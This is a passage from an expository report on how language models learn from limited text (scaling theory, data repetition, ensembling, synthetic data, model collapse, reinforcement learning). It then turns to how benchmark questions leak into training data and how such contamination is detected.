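The scaling law then follows in a few lines. A model that has learned the first n pieces still suffers extra loss wherever it needs one of the others, and adding up those cases gives a total proportional to 1/n^α. Suppose a model needs τ examples to learn a piece. In D tokens, the last piece it manages to learn is the one that appears just τ times, so D/n^(α+1) is proportional to τ, and n grows as D^(1/(α+1)). Substituting this into the remaining loss gives

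remaining loss ∝ 1/D^b, with b = α/(α+1)

This has the same form as the last term in the scaling law. The derivation also implies that the number of pieces learned, n, grows as D^(1/(α+1)), which equals D^(1−b). With b = 0.28, ten times the text multiplies n by 10^0.72, or about 5.2. With the exponent from Besiroglu and colleagues, the factor is about 4.3. If the theory is right, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion would learn four to five times as many facts and skills, while its loss would be a few hundredths of a nat lower.

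Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset that meets their assumptions. It contains 500 tasks, some much more frequent than others. Each task is to determine whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones add up to an odd or even number. Small networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each task dropped suddenly, but the average over all tasks fell smoothly, so a smooth average loss curve doesn't rule out sudden learning of individual tasks.

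The evidence from real language models is weaker. The Pythia models' loss on most tokens fell gradually over several model sizes, which the theory can explain only if most predictions depend on many pieces at once. Michaud and colleagues also grouped tokens that seemed to use the same skill, and found that group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of 1.24. The theory predicted 1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in separate pieces, and they acknowledge that some skills may depend on others.

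The theory can also be checked against the scaling constants, because it predicts that b should equal a/(a+1). The published a of 0.34 gives 0.25, fairly close to the published b of 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants are more reliable but fit the theory worse, since their a of 0.35 gives 0.26 and their b is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also notes that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with longer training. It offers an alternative that predicts equal exponents for size and training, but this fails in other cases. The four- to fivefold increase is best read as an illustration of how much a small change in loss can reflect.

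### What "easy gains" means

The theory suggests a definition of easy gains that holds even if its details are wrong. A gain is easy if the pattern behind it is common enough that the model has already read the examples it needs to learn it. If a model needs τ examples to learn a pattern and has trained on D tokens, the easy gains come from patterns that appear more often than once every D/τ tokens. The claim that easy gains are running out then means that the model has learned most of the patterns above this frequency, and that each pattern it has yet to learn is rare.

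With τ = 100 and 30 trillion tokens, the line is at one appearance per 300 billion tokens. That is about 240 billion words, or 2.4 million novels of 100,000 words. Training on 300 trillion tokens would move the line to one appearance per 3 trillion. The 100 is only a guess based on experiments with small models, and complicated skills may need many more examples than simple facts.

In this sense the claim is well supported. Kandpal and colleagues' accuracy curve shows that the facts models know are the common ones, and the experiments with invented facts show that frequency itself is the cause. The exceptions in *LMEnt* mean that the frequency threshold is not sharp, since models miss some patterns above it and have already learned some below it.

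But the definition applies to each pattern separately. The remaining patterns may still be worth a lot together, because there are far more rare patterns than common ones. A doctor rarely needs to know about any particular rare disease, but one who knew about none of them would often miss a diagnosis. How often something appears in text is also a poor measure of how much people need it. For example, the web contains far more about celebrities than about repairing a particular kind of pump.

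### Whether a lower loss makes a model more useful

This section has so far treated loss as a measure of learning. Someone could object that nobody uses a language model to predict web pages, so a lower loss need not mean a more useful model. In that case, we could infer little from the scaling law about how much extra text improves a model's usefulness.

In the comparison that made the scaling law famous, a small difference in loss accompanied a large difference in ability. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher, which has 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The scaling law predicts that Chinchilla's loss should be lower by about 0.057 nats using Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, or 0.026 using those of Besiroglu and colleagues. Chinchilla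 scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%, and 73.2% against 63.6% on a set of trivia questions.

By either set of constants, going from 30 to 300 trillion tokens would lower the loss by a little over half that amount. The gain in test scores may not be half as large, because the relation between loss and scores can change and the later model starts from a much higher level. Chinchilla also used a slightly different training method, and its larger training set may have contained more of the test material. Still, the comparison shows that a few hundredths of a nat can matter a great deal.

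The benefits were uneven. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. The two models differ in size as well as in training text, so Chinchilla's smaller size may explain the four lower scores. Xu and colleagues' two models were the same size and their losses differed by 0.03 nats, but their results were also uneven. The one with the lower loss scored 10.2 points higher on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but only 2.2 points higher on SciQ, a set of science questions, and it was ahead on only six of eight measures.

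Loss can also fall while a model gets worse, so a lower loss does not always mean that the model knows more. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the pretraining of a model with about a billion weights for 100 passes over a small set of documents. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, fell and then levelled off. The model's recall of facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, and its accuracy on unrelated tasks dropped sharply within the first ten. This was an extreme case, and a single pass over varied text is unlikely to do the same damage.

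The objection therefore undermines predictions of how much useful ability more text will add. It also undermines the inference that a small reduction in loss means there is little left to learn. Finding out what a model would learn from another trillion tokens requires testing it on particular facts and skills, preferably sorted by how often they appear in the training text.

Models may have less need to learn rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, the models no longer did worse on questions with few relevant documents. A model with a search engine can look up a mayor's name, but skills are harder to look up, since a page about an unusual kind of proof is of little use to a model that can't follow it. Kandpal and colleagues tested only factual questions, so their results don't show whether other abilities depend on frequency in the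 same way.

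## Learning without new text

A developer who has used all the good text can still train a model on the same text again, have another model rewrite it, or set the model problems and reward correct answers. All three methods take more computation, which is growing much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation spent on pretraining quadruples each year, while web text grows by about 3% a year.

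### Repeating the text

Until recently, most developers trained large language models on each page only once. In 2023, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* compared this with repeating the data. A model with 8.7 billion weights trained once on 178 billion tokens. Another of the same size trained four times on 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher.

The study also fitted a formula for how much fresh text a repeated training set is worth:

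fresh-text equivalent = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Four passes over a text are about as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes are about as useful as one pass over 10.5 times as much. The limit is about 16 times as much, however many passes there are. Four passes over 30 trillion tokens would therefore do about as much as one pass over 112 trillion fresh tokens. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants for the scaling law, the three extra passes would lower the loss by about 0.009 nats, two thirds of the reduction from ten times as much fresh text. But the largest runs in the study of repeated passes used 900 billion tokens, so this is a long extrapolation.

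More seriously, the formula assumes that extra passes never make a model worse. In the study's own experiments, a model trained for 44 passes got worse partway through. Kim and colleagues point out that the researchers excluded most such runs when they fitted the formula.

Those runs failed because of overfitting, which means learning details of the training text that do not hold elsewhere. Suppose one web page mentions "Karin's dentist". After twenty passes, a large model may predict "dentist" whenever it sees "Karin's", which lowers its loss on that page but raises it on most other pages about a Karin. Early in training, such memorising hardly matters, because learning patterns shared by many pages reduces the loss far more. Once the model has learned most of these patterns, memorising is the main way left to lower the training loss.

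Xu and colleagues prove a version of this for simplified text, in which one part of each sequence identifies the sequence and another carries a general pattern. They show that standard training can minimise the training loss by relying almost entirely on the identifying part.

Larger models overfit more easily because they have more room to memorise, which can leave a developer with computing power and no good way to use it. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) examines a recent scaling law by Lovelace and colleagues that includes a penalty for overfitting. For a training set of 100 million tokens, the law predicts the lowest loss at around 10¹⁸ operations. Beyond that point, a developer who uses the law to plan training gets a worse model by using more computation.

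### Getting more out of 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights on 200 million tokens of web text, the equivalent of about 1,600 novels. With the usual settings, the lowest loss they reached was 3.75. The model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than the one with 600 million, even though they chose the best number of passes through the text for each.

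Their first change was to increase weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Training keeps restoring a weight that helps on many pages, but it restores a weight that helps on only one page only when that page is repeated, and the weight shrinks the rest of the time. This discourages memorising. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but Kim and colleagues got the best results with 0.8 for their smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest.

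With these settings, larger models were always better, and the loss followed a simple curve:

loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

N is the number of weights in billions. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches 3.43, called the asymptote. This is an estimate of the lowest loss a single model could reach by training on this text, however large the model. Kim and colleagues based it on four model sizes. When they repeated the runs from different random starting points, their asymptotes changed by at most 0.02.

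Kim and colleagues then tried ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They trained the models on the same text with the same settings, but with different random starting weights and a different order of pages. Each model memorises somewhat different chance details of the text, which partly cancel out in the average, while the patterns that all the models learned remain. Kim and colleagues also cite a theory that a single network tends to learn only one of several useful clues, and that separately trained networks learn different ones.

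An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size. As the ensemble grew, its loss approached 3.34. Training each member for twice as many passes with half the weight decay lowered this limit to 3.27. This makes each member overfit more, but the averaging more than makes up for it.

| Training method, all with 200 million tokens | Loss |
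|---|---|
| Usual settings, best result | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, one ever-larger model (asymptote) | 3.43 |
| Ever more models of 300 million weights (asymptote) | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for ensembles (asymptote) | 3.27 |
| Ever more models, each ever larger (asymptote) | 3.17 |

Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. That figure depends on extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, performed as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text.

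Every member of an ensemble has to run for each prediction. Distillation avoids most of this computation by training a small model to imitate a larger system. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, mixed this with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new model with 300 million weights on the mixture. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of the computation per prediction.

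The lower losses also led to better test results. The best ensemble beat the best model with the usual settings by an average of about 9% across three benchmarks. The team ran these benchmarks only after choosing its methods.

No one knows whether any of this works at the scale of commercial models. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the saving would stay about the same for larger training sets. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 20,000 times as many tokens as their largest set contained. Compute is a further obstacle. The largest model Kim and colleagues trained had 140 times as many weights as the usual ratio of 20 tokens per weight would give. At the same proportion, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would have 210 trillion weights. Eight passes would take about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, six times the compute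 at which Epoch AI projects that developers will have used the full stock of text.

The methods may be useful sooner for subjects with little text. Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token mathematical collection. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, compared with 39.2% for a model trained on the whole collection. But the model trained on the whole collection used settings from an earlier paper. Better settings and repeating the data raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, so similar tuning might also have improved the model trained on the whole collection.

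Two papers from 2026 build on this work. In one, Xu and colleagues added their masked-input exercise, which makes it harder for a model to continue a page from memory. Adding it to strong weight decay had about the same effect as training on 1.3 times as much distinct text. It reduced loss by 0.006 nats for a model with 72 million weights and by about 0.03 nats for the two largest models. Their training sets had at most 400 million tokens, even fewer than Kim and colleagues'.

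Baron and colleagues worked out rules for choosing the weight decay and the number of ensemble members in advance, because trying dozens of settings on a large model takes too much compute. With 100 million training tokens, the earlier method reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations. Their method reached 3.27 with the same compute and less than 3.20 with ten times as much. They fitted the rules to smaller runs, and the rules still worked at 12 times the largest compute budget used in the fitting.

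According to one of these rules, training two models is better than training one when the compute budget exceeds about 14,000 × U^1.9 operations, where U is the number of distinct tokens. For 20 trillion tokens, the threshold is 2.6 × 10²⁹ operations. Nvidia used about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train Nemotron 3 Ultra on that many tokens, by the formula C = 6WD, which is about 1/40,000 of the threshold. The rule comes from training sets of at most 400 million tokens and could be far off at this size, but it suggests that developers who train on trillions of tokens still have better uses for extra computation than ensembles.

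### Text that models write

A developer can have a model rewrite a page instead of repeating it word for word. The new version presents the same facts in a different context. In experiments by Behnia and colleagues, seeing facts in more varied contexts helped small models recall them in new contexts.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how much rewriting helps. They started with 200 million tokens from 164,000 web documents and had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrite each document as an encyclopaedia article up to 32 times. At 32 versions, this produced about 3.7 billion tokens of new text, more than 18 times as much as the original. A model trained on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites had a loss of 3.41 on ordinary web text, compared with 3.55 for the originals alone. By their estimate, reaching 3.41 without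 rewriting would take 1.48 times as much real text. The gain had nearly levelled off at 32 versions.

Joining all the versions of a page into one long document, with the original at the end, raised the figure from 1.48 to 1.64. Cutting each page into pieces and having Llama explain how each piece leads to the next gave the best result, 1.80. Neither method levelled off as clearly as plain rewriting. All three also improved on what ensembling could achieve with real text alone, so the gains from these methods and from ensembling at least partly add together.

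Rewriting a page adds no information about the world, since everything in the new version must come from the page or from the rewriting model. It may still help, because a model does not learn everything in a page from reading it. If three web pages mention a village's first mayor, 32 rewrites of each would bring the total to 99 mentions, and in Lu and Zhang's experiments most learning of facts happened between about 10 and 100 mentions. Rewriting could therefore teach the model a fact it would otherwise have missed, though it could not supply the mayor's date of birth if nobody had published it.

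The small model may also have learned some things from the rewriting model, Llama 3.1, rather than from the 200 million tokens, since Llama had trained on trillions. Kim and colleagues reply that the gains were larger when the model being trained was five times as big, although a stronger model should have less to learn from Llama. They also cite a study in which Llama 3.1 8B improved on a factual task by training on its own rewrites. Training the rewriting model on the same limited text would be the cleanest test, but they say this is too expensive at a size where the model could follow instructions. The question matters most for the leading developers, because they have no stronger model to learn from.

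Meta's *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studied rewriting on a larger scale, with more than 1,000 models. With large training budgets, models trained on a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and the best share of rewritten text was about 30%. Training only on artificial textbooks gave notably worse results on many kinds of text. The speed-up measures training time saved, so it is not comparable with the figure of 1.48, which measures how much real text the rewriting replaces.

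Rewriting text with models of more than about 8 billion weights did not necessarily produce better training text. This fits the idea that rewriting helps mainly by presenting the same material differently. If it helped mainly by passing on the model's own knowledge, larger models, which have more of it, should produce better text. Rewriting can also add reworded test questions to the training set.

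### Whether models can live on their own output

The best-known objection to synthetic text is model collapse, in which each generation of models is worse than the last because it trains on the output of earlier ones. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes a 2024 demonstration by Shumailov and colleagues and attributes the collapse to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

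*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a simple case that involves no language. Suppose someone measures the heights of 100 people and fits a bell curve to them. They then draw 100 invented heights from the curve, fit a new curve to those, and so on. With the standard formula for the variance, each round multiplies the variance by 1 − 1/100 on average. After 100 rounds about 37% of it is left, and eventually all the invented heights are the same.

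In text, collapse removes rare facts first, and these are the kind of knowledge that models still lack. If a fact appears in one document in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of omitting it. A model trained only on that sample cannot learn the fact, and neither can any later model in the chain.

In these examples, each generation's data replaces the data of the one before. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models did not collapse when the researchers kept the real data and added the synthetic data to it. Later researchers have questioned how much this solves. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that a model trained on such a growing mixture can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites one paper that found collapse even in mixtures and another that argues adding data only delays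 it.

Researchers disagree partly because they use "collapse" to mean different things. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines total collapse as losing all information about the original data. Mixing real and synthetic data could prevent that and still produce a somewhat worse model. Researchers agree more about training only on synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey, describes collapse as inevitable in that case, and says that it typically appears within a few generations when there is too little fresh real data.

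Developers still have the human text they collected earlier, so they have no reason to train only on synthetic data. The distillation experiment by Kim and colleagues also shows that a model's output can be useful. When they trained a new model on a mixture of real text and text from a single model of the same size, it did much better than the model that had produced the text. A more realistic danger is that new web pages increasingly contain unlabelled machine-written text, so each new crawl adds less human writing than its size suggests.

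Most collapse experiments also train each model on unfiltered output from the previous one, but developers can choose which output to keep. For example, if they keep only the computer programs that run correctly, that test adds information the model did not have. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* leaves the effect of filtering by people to future work.

### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning uses such checks directly. It needs problems whose answers a program can mark right or wrong, but nobody has to write out the solutions. Each mark provides at most 0.69 nats of information, the same as a single token predicted with probability one half, even if the answer is thousands of tokens long.

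Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use the ones it has more reliably. To find out, they compare the model before and after, and allow many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p at each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. If training raises its success rate to 90%, the ability seems new when measured by pass@1, even though 256 attempts would probably have revealed it before training.

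*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) made this comparison across several model families, benchmarks and training algorithms. It found that all the lines of reasoning in the trained models were already present in the models they started from. The original models could also solve some problems that the trained ones could not. Training makes rewarded lines of reasoning more likely, which necessarily makes others less likely, including some that were right for other problems.

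If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training allows 16 attempts at each problem, the chance of even one success is 0.16%. When all 16 fail, they get the same score, which gives the algorithm no basis for favouring one over another. The model therefore learns mainly from problems it can already solve occasionally.

However, pass@k can overstate the original model's ability. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses will include the correct one about 23% of the time. A correct final number therefore does not prove that the model produced a correct argument.

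The distinction between new and existing abilities also fails on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, a model gets each step right 80% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is about 4 in 10²⁰, so no realistic number of attempts would be enough. If training raises the success rate to 99% per step, the chance of completing the whole task correctly rises to 13%. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now do something that was practically impossible before. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them, which makes the original model look worse than it probably is.

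*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) later reported a method that raised pass@256 as well as pass@1 for models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The method first uses repeated attempts to find the problems that a model can barely solve or cannot solve at all. A teacher then guides the model on those problems, and reinforcement learning consolidates what the model has picked up.

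This shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its earlier limits. It does not show that rewards alone can do so, because the new reasoning came from the teacher. Both papers are compatible with the view that rewards make a model more reliable on problems it can sometimes solve, but that it needs outside help with problems it always fails. A model may also progress gradually to harder problems without a teacher, by mastering easier ones first.

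As a substitute for new text, reinforcement learning is most promising in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. It is much less useful for teaching models the rare facts they still lack. A model cannot work out who was mayor of a village by guessing names unless somebody already has the answer to check the guesses against.

### Sutskever's view and the evidence against it

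Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, made the best-known statements that text is running out. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports a talk he gave in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. He said that pretraining in its current form would "unquestionably end" because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet. He compared text to a fossil fuel that people had used up, and expected agents and synthetic data to come next.

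"Used up" was too strong, according to the estimates of Villalobos and colleagues. The largest disclosed training sets of 2024 had fewer than 20 trillion tokens, and the indexed web probably contains more than twice as much good text. Sutskever was more careful in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called the data "very clearly finite" and said that pretraining would run out of it "at some point", but mentioned signs that Google had found a way to get more out of pretraining with its Gemini models. He also doubted that training at 100 times the present scale would transform what models can do. He has an interest in being right about this, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, is betting on new research ideas rather than scale.

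Sutskever's more important claim is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. A fifteen-year-old has come across only a tiny fraction of the text that a model trains on, but makes fewer basic mistakes. One objection is that evolution has prepared people for such tasks. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement but not for mathematics and programming, which he thinks are too recent for evolution to have shaped. He concludes that people have a better way of learning, and that machines could probably have one too. His one reservation is that human brain cells may do more computation than researchers think.

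If he is right, the limited supply of text is a problem only for present methods, since people learn from much less. The experiments with 200 million tokens partly support this. Fairly simple changes cut the amount of text needed by a factor of five, which means that the usual training method wastes much of the text it uses. But this saving is small compared with the difference between a library of books and trillions of tokens.

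Sutskever also suggests why models do well on tests but make elementary mistakes in use, such as bringing back one bug while fixing another. Developers choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, and he suspects that they take inspiration from the benchmarks they want to do well on. He compares such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and thinks a student who did well after 100 hours would probably have the better career. He supports this explanation with an analogy and anecdotes, and offers no measurements of how much of the gap between test results and performance in use it accounts for.

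The main evidence against a slowdown is that models have kept improving. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, rose by about 14 to 15 points a year from 2024 to September 2026. The largest disclosed training sets did not grow between April 2025 and April 2026. If progress had depended on ever more text, and if the leading laboratories' training sets had also stopped growing, the best score should have risen more slowly.

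The second condition is a big assumption, because the companies with the highest scores do not publish their token totals. The index also cannot separate the possible causes of progress. If models learned less from each new trillion tokens but more from reinforcement learning, the index could rise just as steadily. Sutskever expects other methods to take over from pretraining, so a steady rise is compatible with his view of text. It counts more against the stronger claim that a shortage of text has already slowed progress overall, but nobody knows how fast the index would have risen with unlimited text.

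The index is even less informative about generalisation. It measures how well models do on benchmarks, regardless of how much training they had, whereas Sutskever's complaint is about how much training they need and how far the results carry over. As Patel remarked in the interview, models are already better than the average person at language, mathematics and programming, but they can still be worse at learning. Developers would raise the index by choosing training tasks that resemble the benchmarks, even if the models were no better at anything else.

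## How test questions get into training data and how they are detected

Developers can also train a model on the benchmark itself, often without meaning to. Researchers usually put their benchmarks online so that others can use them, and the next web crawl may collect them.

### Routes into the training data

Test questions get into training data most directly through the benchmark's own files. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with 23 to 220 million weights, on the public test questions of HELM-lite, a set of ten tests from Stanford University. After training on nine of the ten tests, a model with 69 million weights scored 88.5% on MMLU, one of those nine, compared with 80.9% for the best model on the public ranking in May 2025. On the tenth test, OpenBookQA, the small model scored 0%, while the best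 model on the ranking scored 97.2%.

This was deliberate cheating, with about 50 passes over the questions. A stray copy in a web crawl probably raises scores much less. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that a single copy of a test in the training data barely affects the score.

A model can also learn the answers from other web pages. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 programming problems from 12 public Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points out that the projects' code and release notes are public and widely discussed. A model that trains on a project's current code has trained on the solutions, even if its developer deleted every copy of the benchmark from the training data.

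Some benchmarks share a source with the training data. Oren and colleagues mention SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages, and MMLU, which includes questions from professional exams. A preparation website for those exams may contain the same questions without mentioning MMLU.

Test questions can also enter the training data during post-training, for which developers collect problems with checkable answers. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) distinguishes two forms of this contamination. A model may train on a test question together with a stronger model's answer, or it may attempt the question during reinforcement learning and receive a reward. In the second case, the training data need not contain a written solution.

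A model can also find a test question after training. If it can search the web during the test, it may come across the benchmark's files or a page that discusses the answer. Filtering the training data doesn't prevent this. Testers can switch off the search tool, block known sites or check the search log afterwards, but a blocklist will miss any page they didn't know about.

### Why larger training sets contain more test questions

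Suppose that copies of a test question appear on average once per 10 trillion tokens of web text. This rate is invented, but it shows how the size of the training set matters. If the copies are scattered at random, the chance that D trillion tokens contain at least one is

P = 1 − e^(−D/10)

This gives 9.5% at 1 trillion tokens, 63% at 10 trillion and 95% at 30 trillion, before any filtering. Chinchilla's training set of 1.4 trillion tokens would have contained about 130 of 1,000 such questions. A training set the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would contain about 960, if it consisted entirely of distinct web text.

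A filter has to remove nearly all the copies to reverse this. If it removes 90% of them, the rate drops to one copy per 100 trillion tokens, and a given question still has a 26% chance of appearing in 30 trillion tokens. Lowering that chance to 5% would require removing about 98% of the copies.

In practice, a popular question may have hundreds of copies and an obscure one none, so at the same average rate, more questions stay out of the training data than the formula predicts. Pages from before a benchmark's release cannot contain its files, though they may contain the material it came from.

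### Filters that compare strings of text

Before training, developers can search their text for known test questions and delete what they find. The usual methods compare strings of characters or words.

A 13-token filter lists every run of 13 consecutive tokens in each test question, then flags any page of the training text that contains one of them. A question of 40 tokens has 28 such runs (tokens 1 to 13, 2 to 14 and so on). If a copy of that question has different tokens at positions 10, 20 and 30, no run of 13 is intact and the filter misses the copy. Questions shorter than 13 tokens need a separate rule.

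Matching shorter runs of words would catch more edited copies, but it would also wrongly flag a lot of text. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) compared held-out text from the Pile, the collection that the Pythia models trained on, with the training part. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word runs in held-out Wikipedia text also appeared in the training part, as did 76.9% of those in held-out code. The Pile's developers had already removed held-out documents that duplicated training documents, so this overlap comes from stock phrases, quotations and standard code.

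A 50-character filter first removes spaces and punctuation, so differences in layout do not matter. It then takes a few 50-character stretches from the test question, such as three chosen at random, and flags any page that contains one of them. Suppose someone has replaced one five-letter word in the middle of a 200-character question. Each stretch has a 36% chance of touching that word, so the chance that all three touch it is less than 5%, and the filter nearly always finds the copy. But 50 characters without spaces is about ten English words, so if someone has changed a word in every line, the copy may have no unchanged stretch that long.

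MinHash compares whole documents, and developers use it mainly to remove near-copies of pages. It starts by listing the runs of, say, five words in each document. The similarity J of two documents is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in the two together. Comparing billions of documents in pairs would take too long, so the program assigns a pseudo-random number to every run and keeps only the smallest number in each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number is J. The program repeats this with, for example, 100 different numberings, and puts the results into 20 groups of five. It flags two documents if all five numbers agree in at least one group:

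P(flagged) = 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰

Two documents with a similarity of 0.8 are almost certain to be flagged. At 0.5 the chance is 47%, and at 0.3 it is 5%.

MinHash is bad at finding a test question inside a long page. A question of 60 words has 56 runs of five words, and a page of 3,000 words has 2,996. Even if the page contains the whole question, the Jaccard similarity of the two is only about 0.019, and the chance that MinHash matches them is practically zero. A developer who has removed near-copies with MinHash may therefore still have thousands of test questions in the training data, quoted in forum threads.

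All three methods also miss questions that have been translated or completely reworded. Benchmark authors can make filtering easier by adding a canary string, a unique marker that developers can use to find and exclude the file. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly for these markers and protecting benchmark files with passwords. However, someone who copies a single question to another site will probably not copy the marker.

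### Testing whether a model knows the order of the questions

Outsiders cannot search the training data of a closed model, so they have to look for traces of test questions in the model itself. Oren and colleagues test whether the model has learned the order of the questions. If a benchmark's creators shuffled the questions before publishing them, a model that never trained on the file should assign the published order no higher probability than any other. Training on the file may raise that probability, because the model can learn which question comes next.

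The tester joins the questions together in their published order and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to the tokens, then does the same for shuffled versions. With 100 shuffles, the published order would score highest by chance one time in 101, so this test can never give a p-value below about 0.01. Oren and colleagues got stronger results by splitting the benchmark into 50 parts, shuffling the questions within each part, and testing whether the published order was more probable than the average shuffled order across the 50 parts.

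To find out how many copies of a test set must be in the training data for the test to detect it, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on 20.2 billion tokens that included ten test sets, most with 500 to 1,000 questions. The p-values were below 1 in 10 billion for test sets with ten or more copies, but the test did not detect those with a single copy. In further experiments, the threshold was around four copies.

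Oren and colleagues then tested four open models, including LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The strongest sign of it was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral on a set of science questions. With about 30 comparisons, chance alone would produce a value that low about 3% of the time, and they treat the result as borderline.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and found signs of contamination in instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral, but not in the base Gemma model. An accidental pattern in the order of the questions should have affected both versions of Gemma, so the difference suggests that the benchmarks entered the training data during post-training.

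The order test rarely flags a model that was not trained on the test file, provided that the published order is random, but it can easily miss one that was. It detects only word-for-word copies of the file in its original order, so it misses reworded questions, single questions quoted in forums and reshuffled files. It also requires the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, which many commercial services do not provide. It is unclear whether four copies of a file would still be enough for detection in 30 trillion tokens of training data. Oren and colleagues expect larger models to memorise more, but their training set was about 1,500 times smaller than that.

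### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest method uses the model's loss, which tends to be slightly lower on text it was trained on. Some texts are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them, so other methods subtract a second model's loss on the same text or compare the loss with that on slightly altered versions of the text. Researchers measure success by the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

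Duan and colleagues tested five methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. The AUC reached about 0.72 on computer code, but no method got above 0.6 on any other kind of text, and most results were close to 0.5. They suggest this is because the models passed over a very large training set about once, so each text left little trace, and because the texts inside and outside the training set shared many phrases. Consistent with this, the methods worked better on models trained for more passes, and when the outside texts shared few phrases with the training data.

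Earlier studies had reported much better results, but many compared old training texts with newer texts from outside the training data. When Duan and colleagues used Wikipedia articles created after August 2023 as the outside texts, the AUC of one method rose from 0.58 to 0.80. Language and topics change over time, so the method may have detected the age of the articles rather than whether the model had trained on them. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in a popular test of these methods, where a program that only counted words, without using the model, identified 94.7% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others.

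Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using a model saved partway through training. The training texts were in random order, so the only difference between the earlier and later texts was whether the model had already trained on them. For six methods and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, the AUC was between 0.487 and 0.513, and no result was significantly better than guessing.

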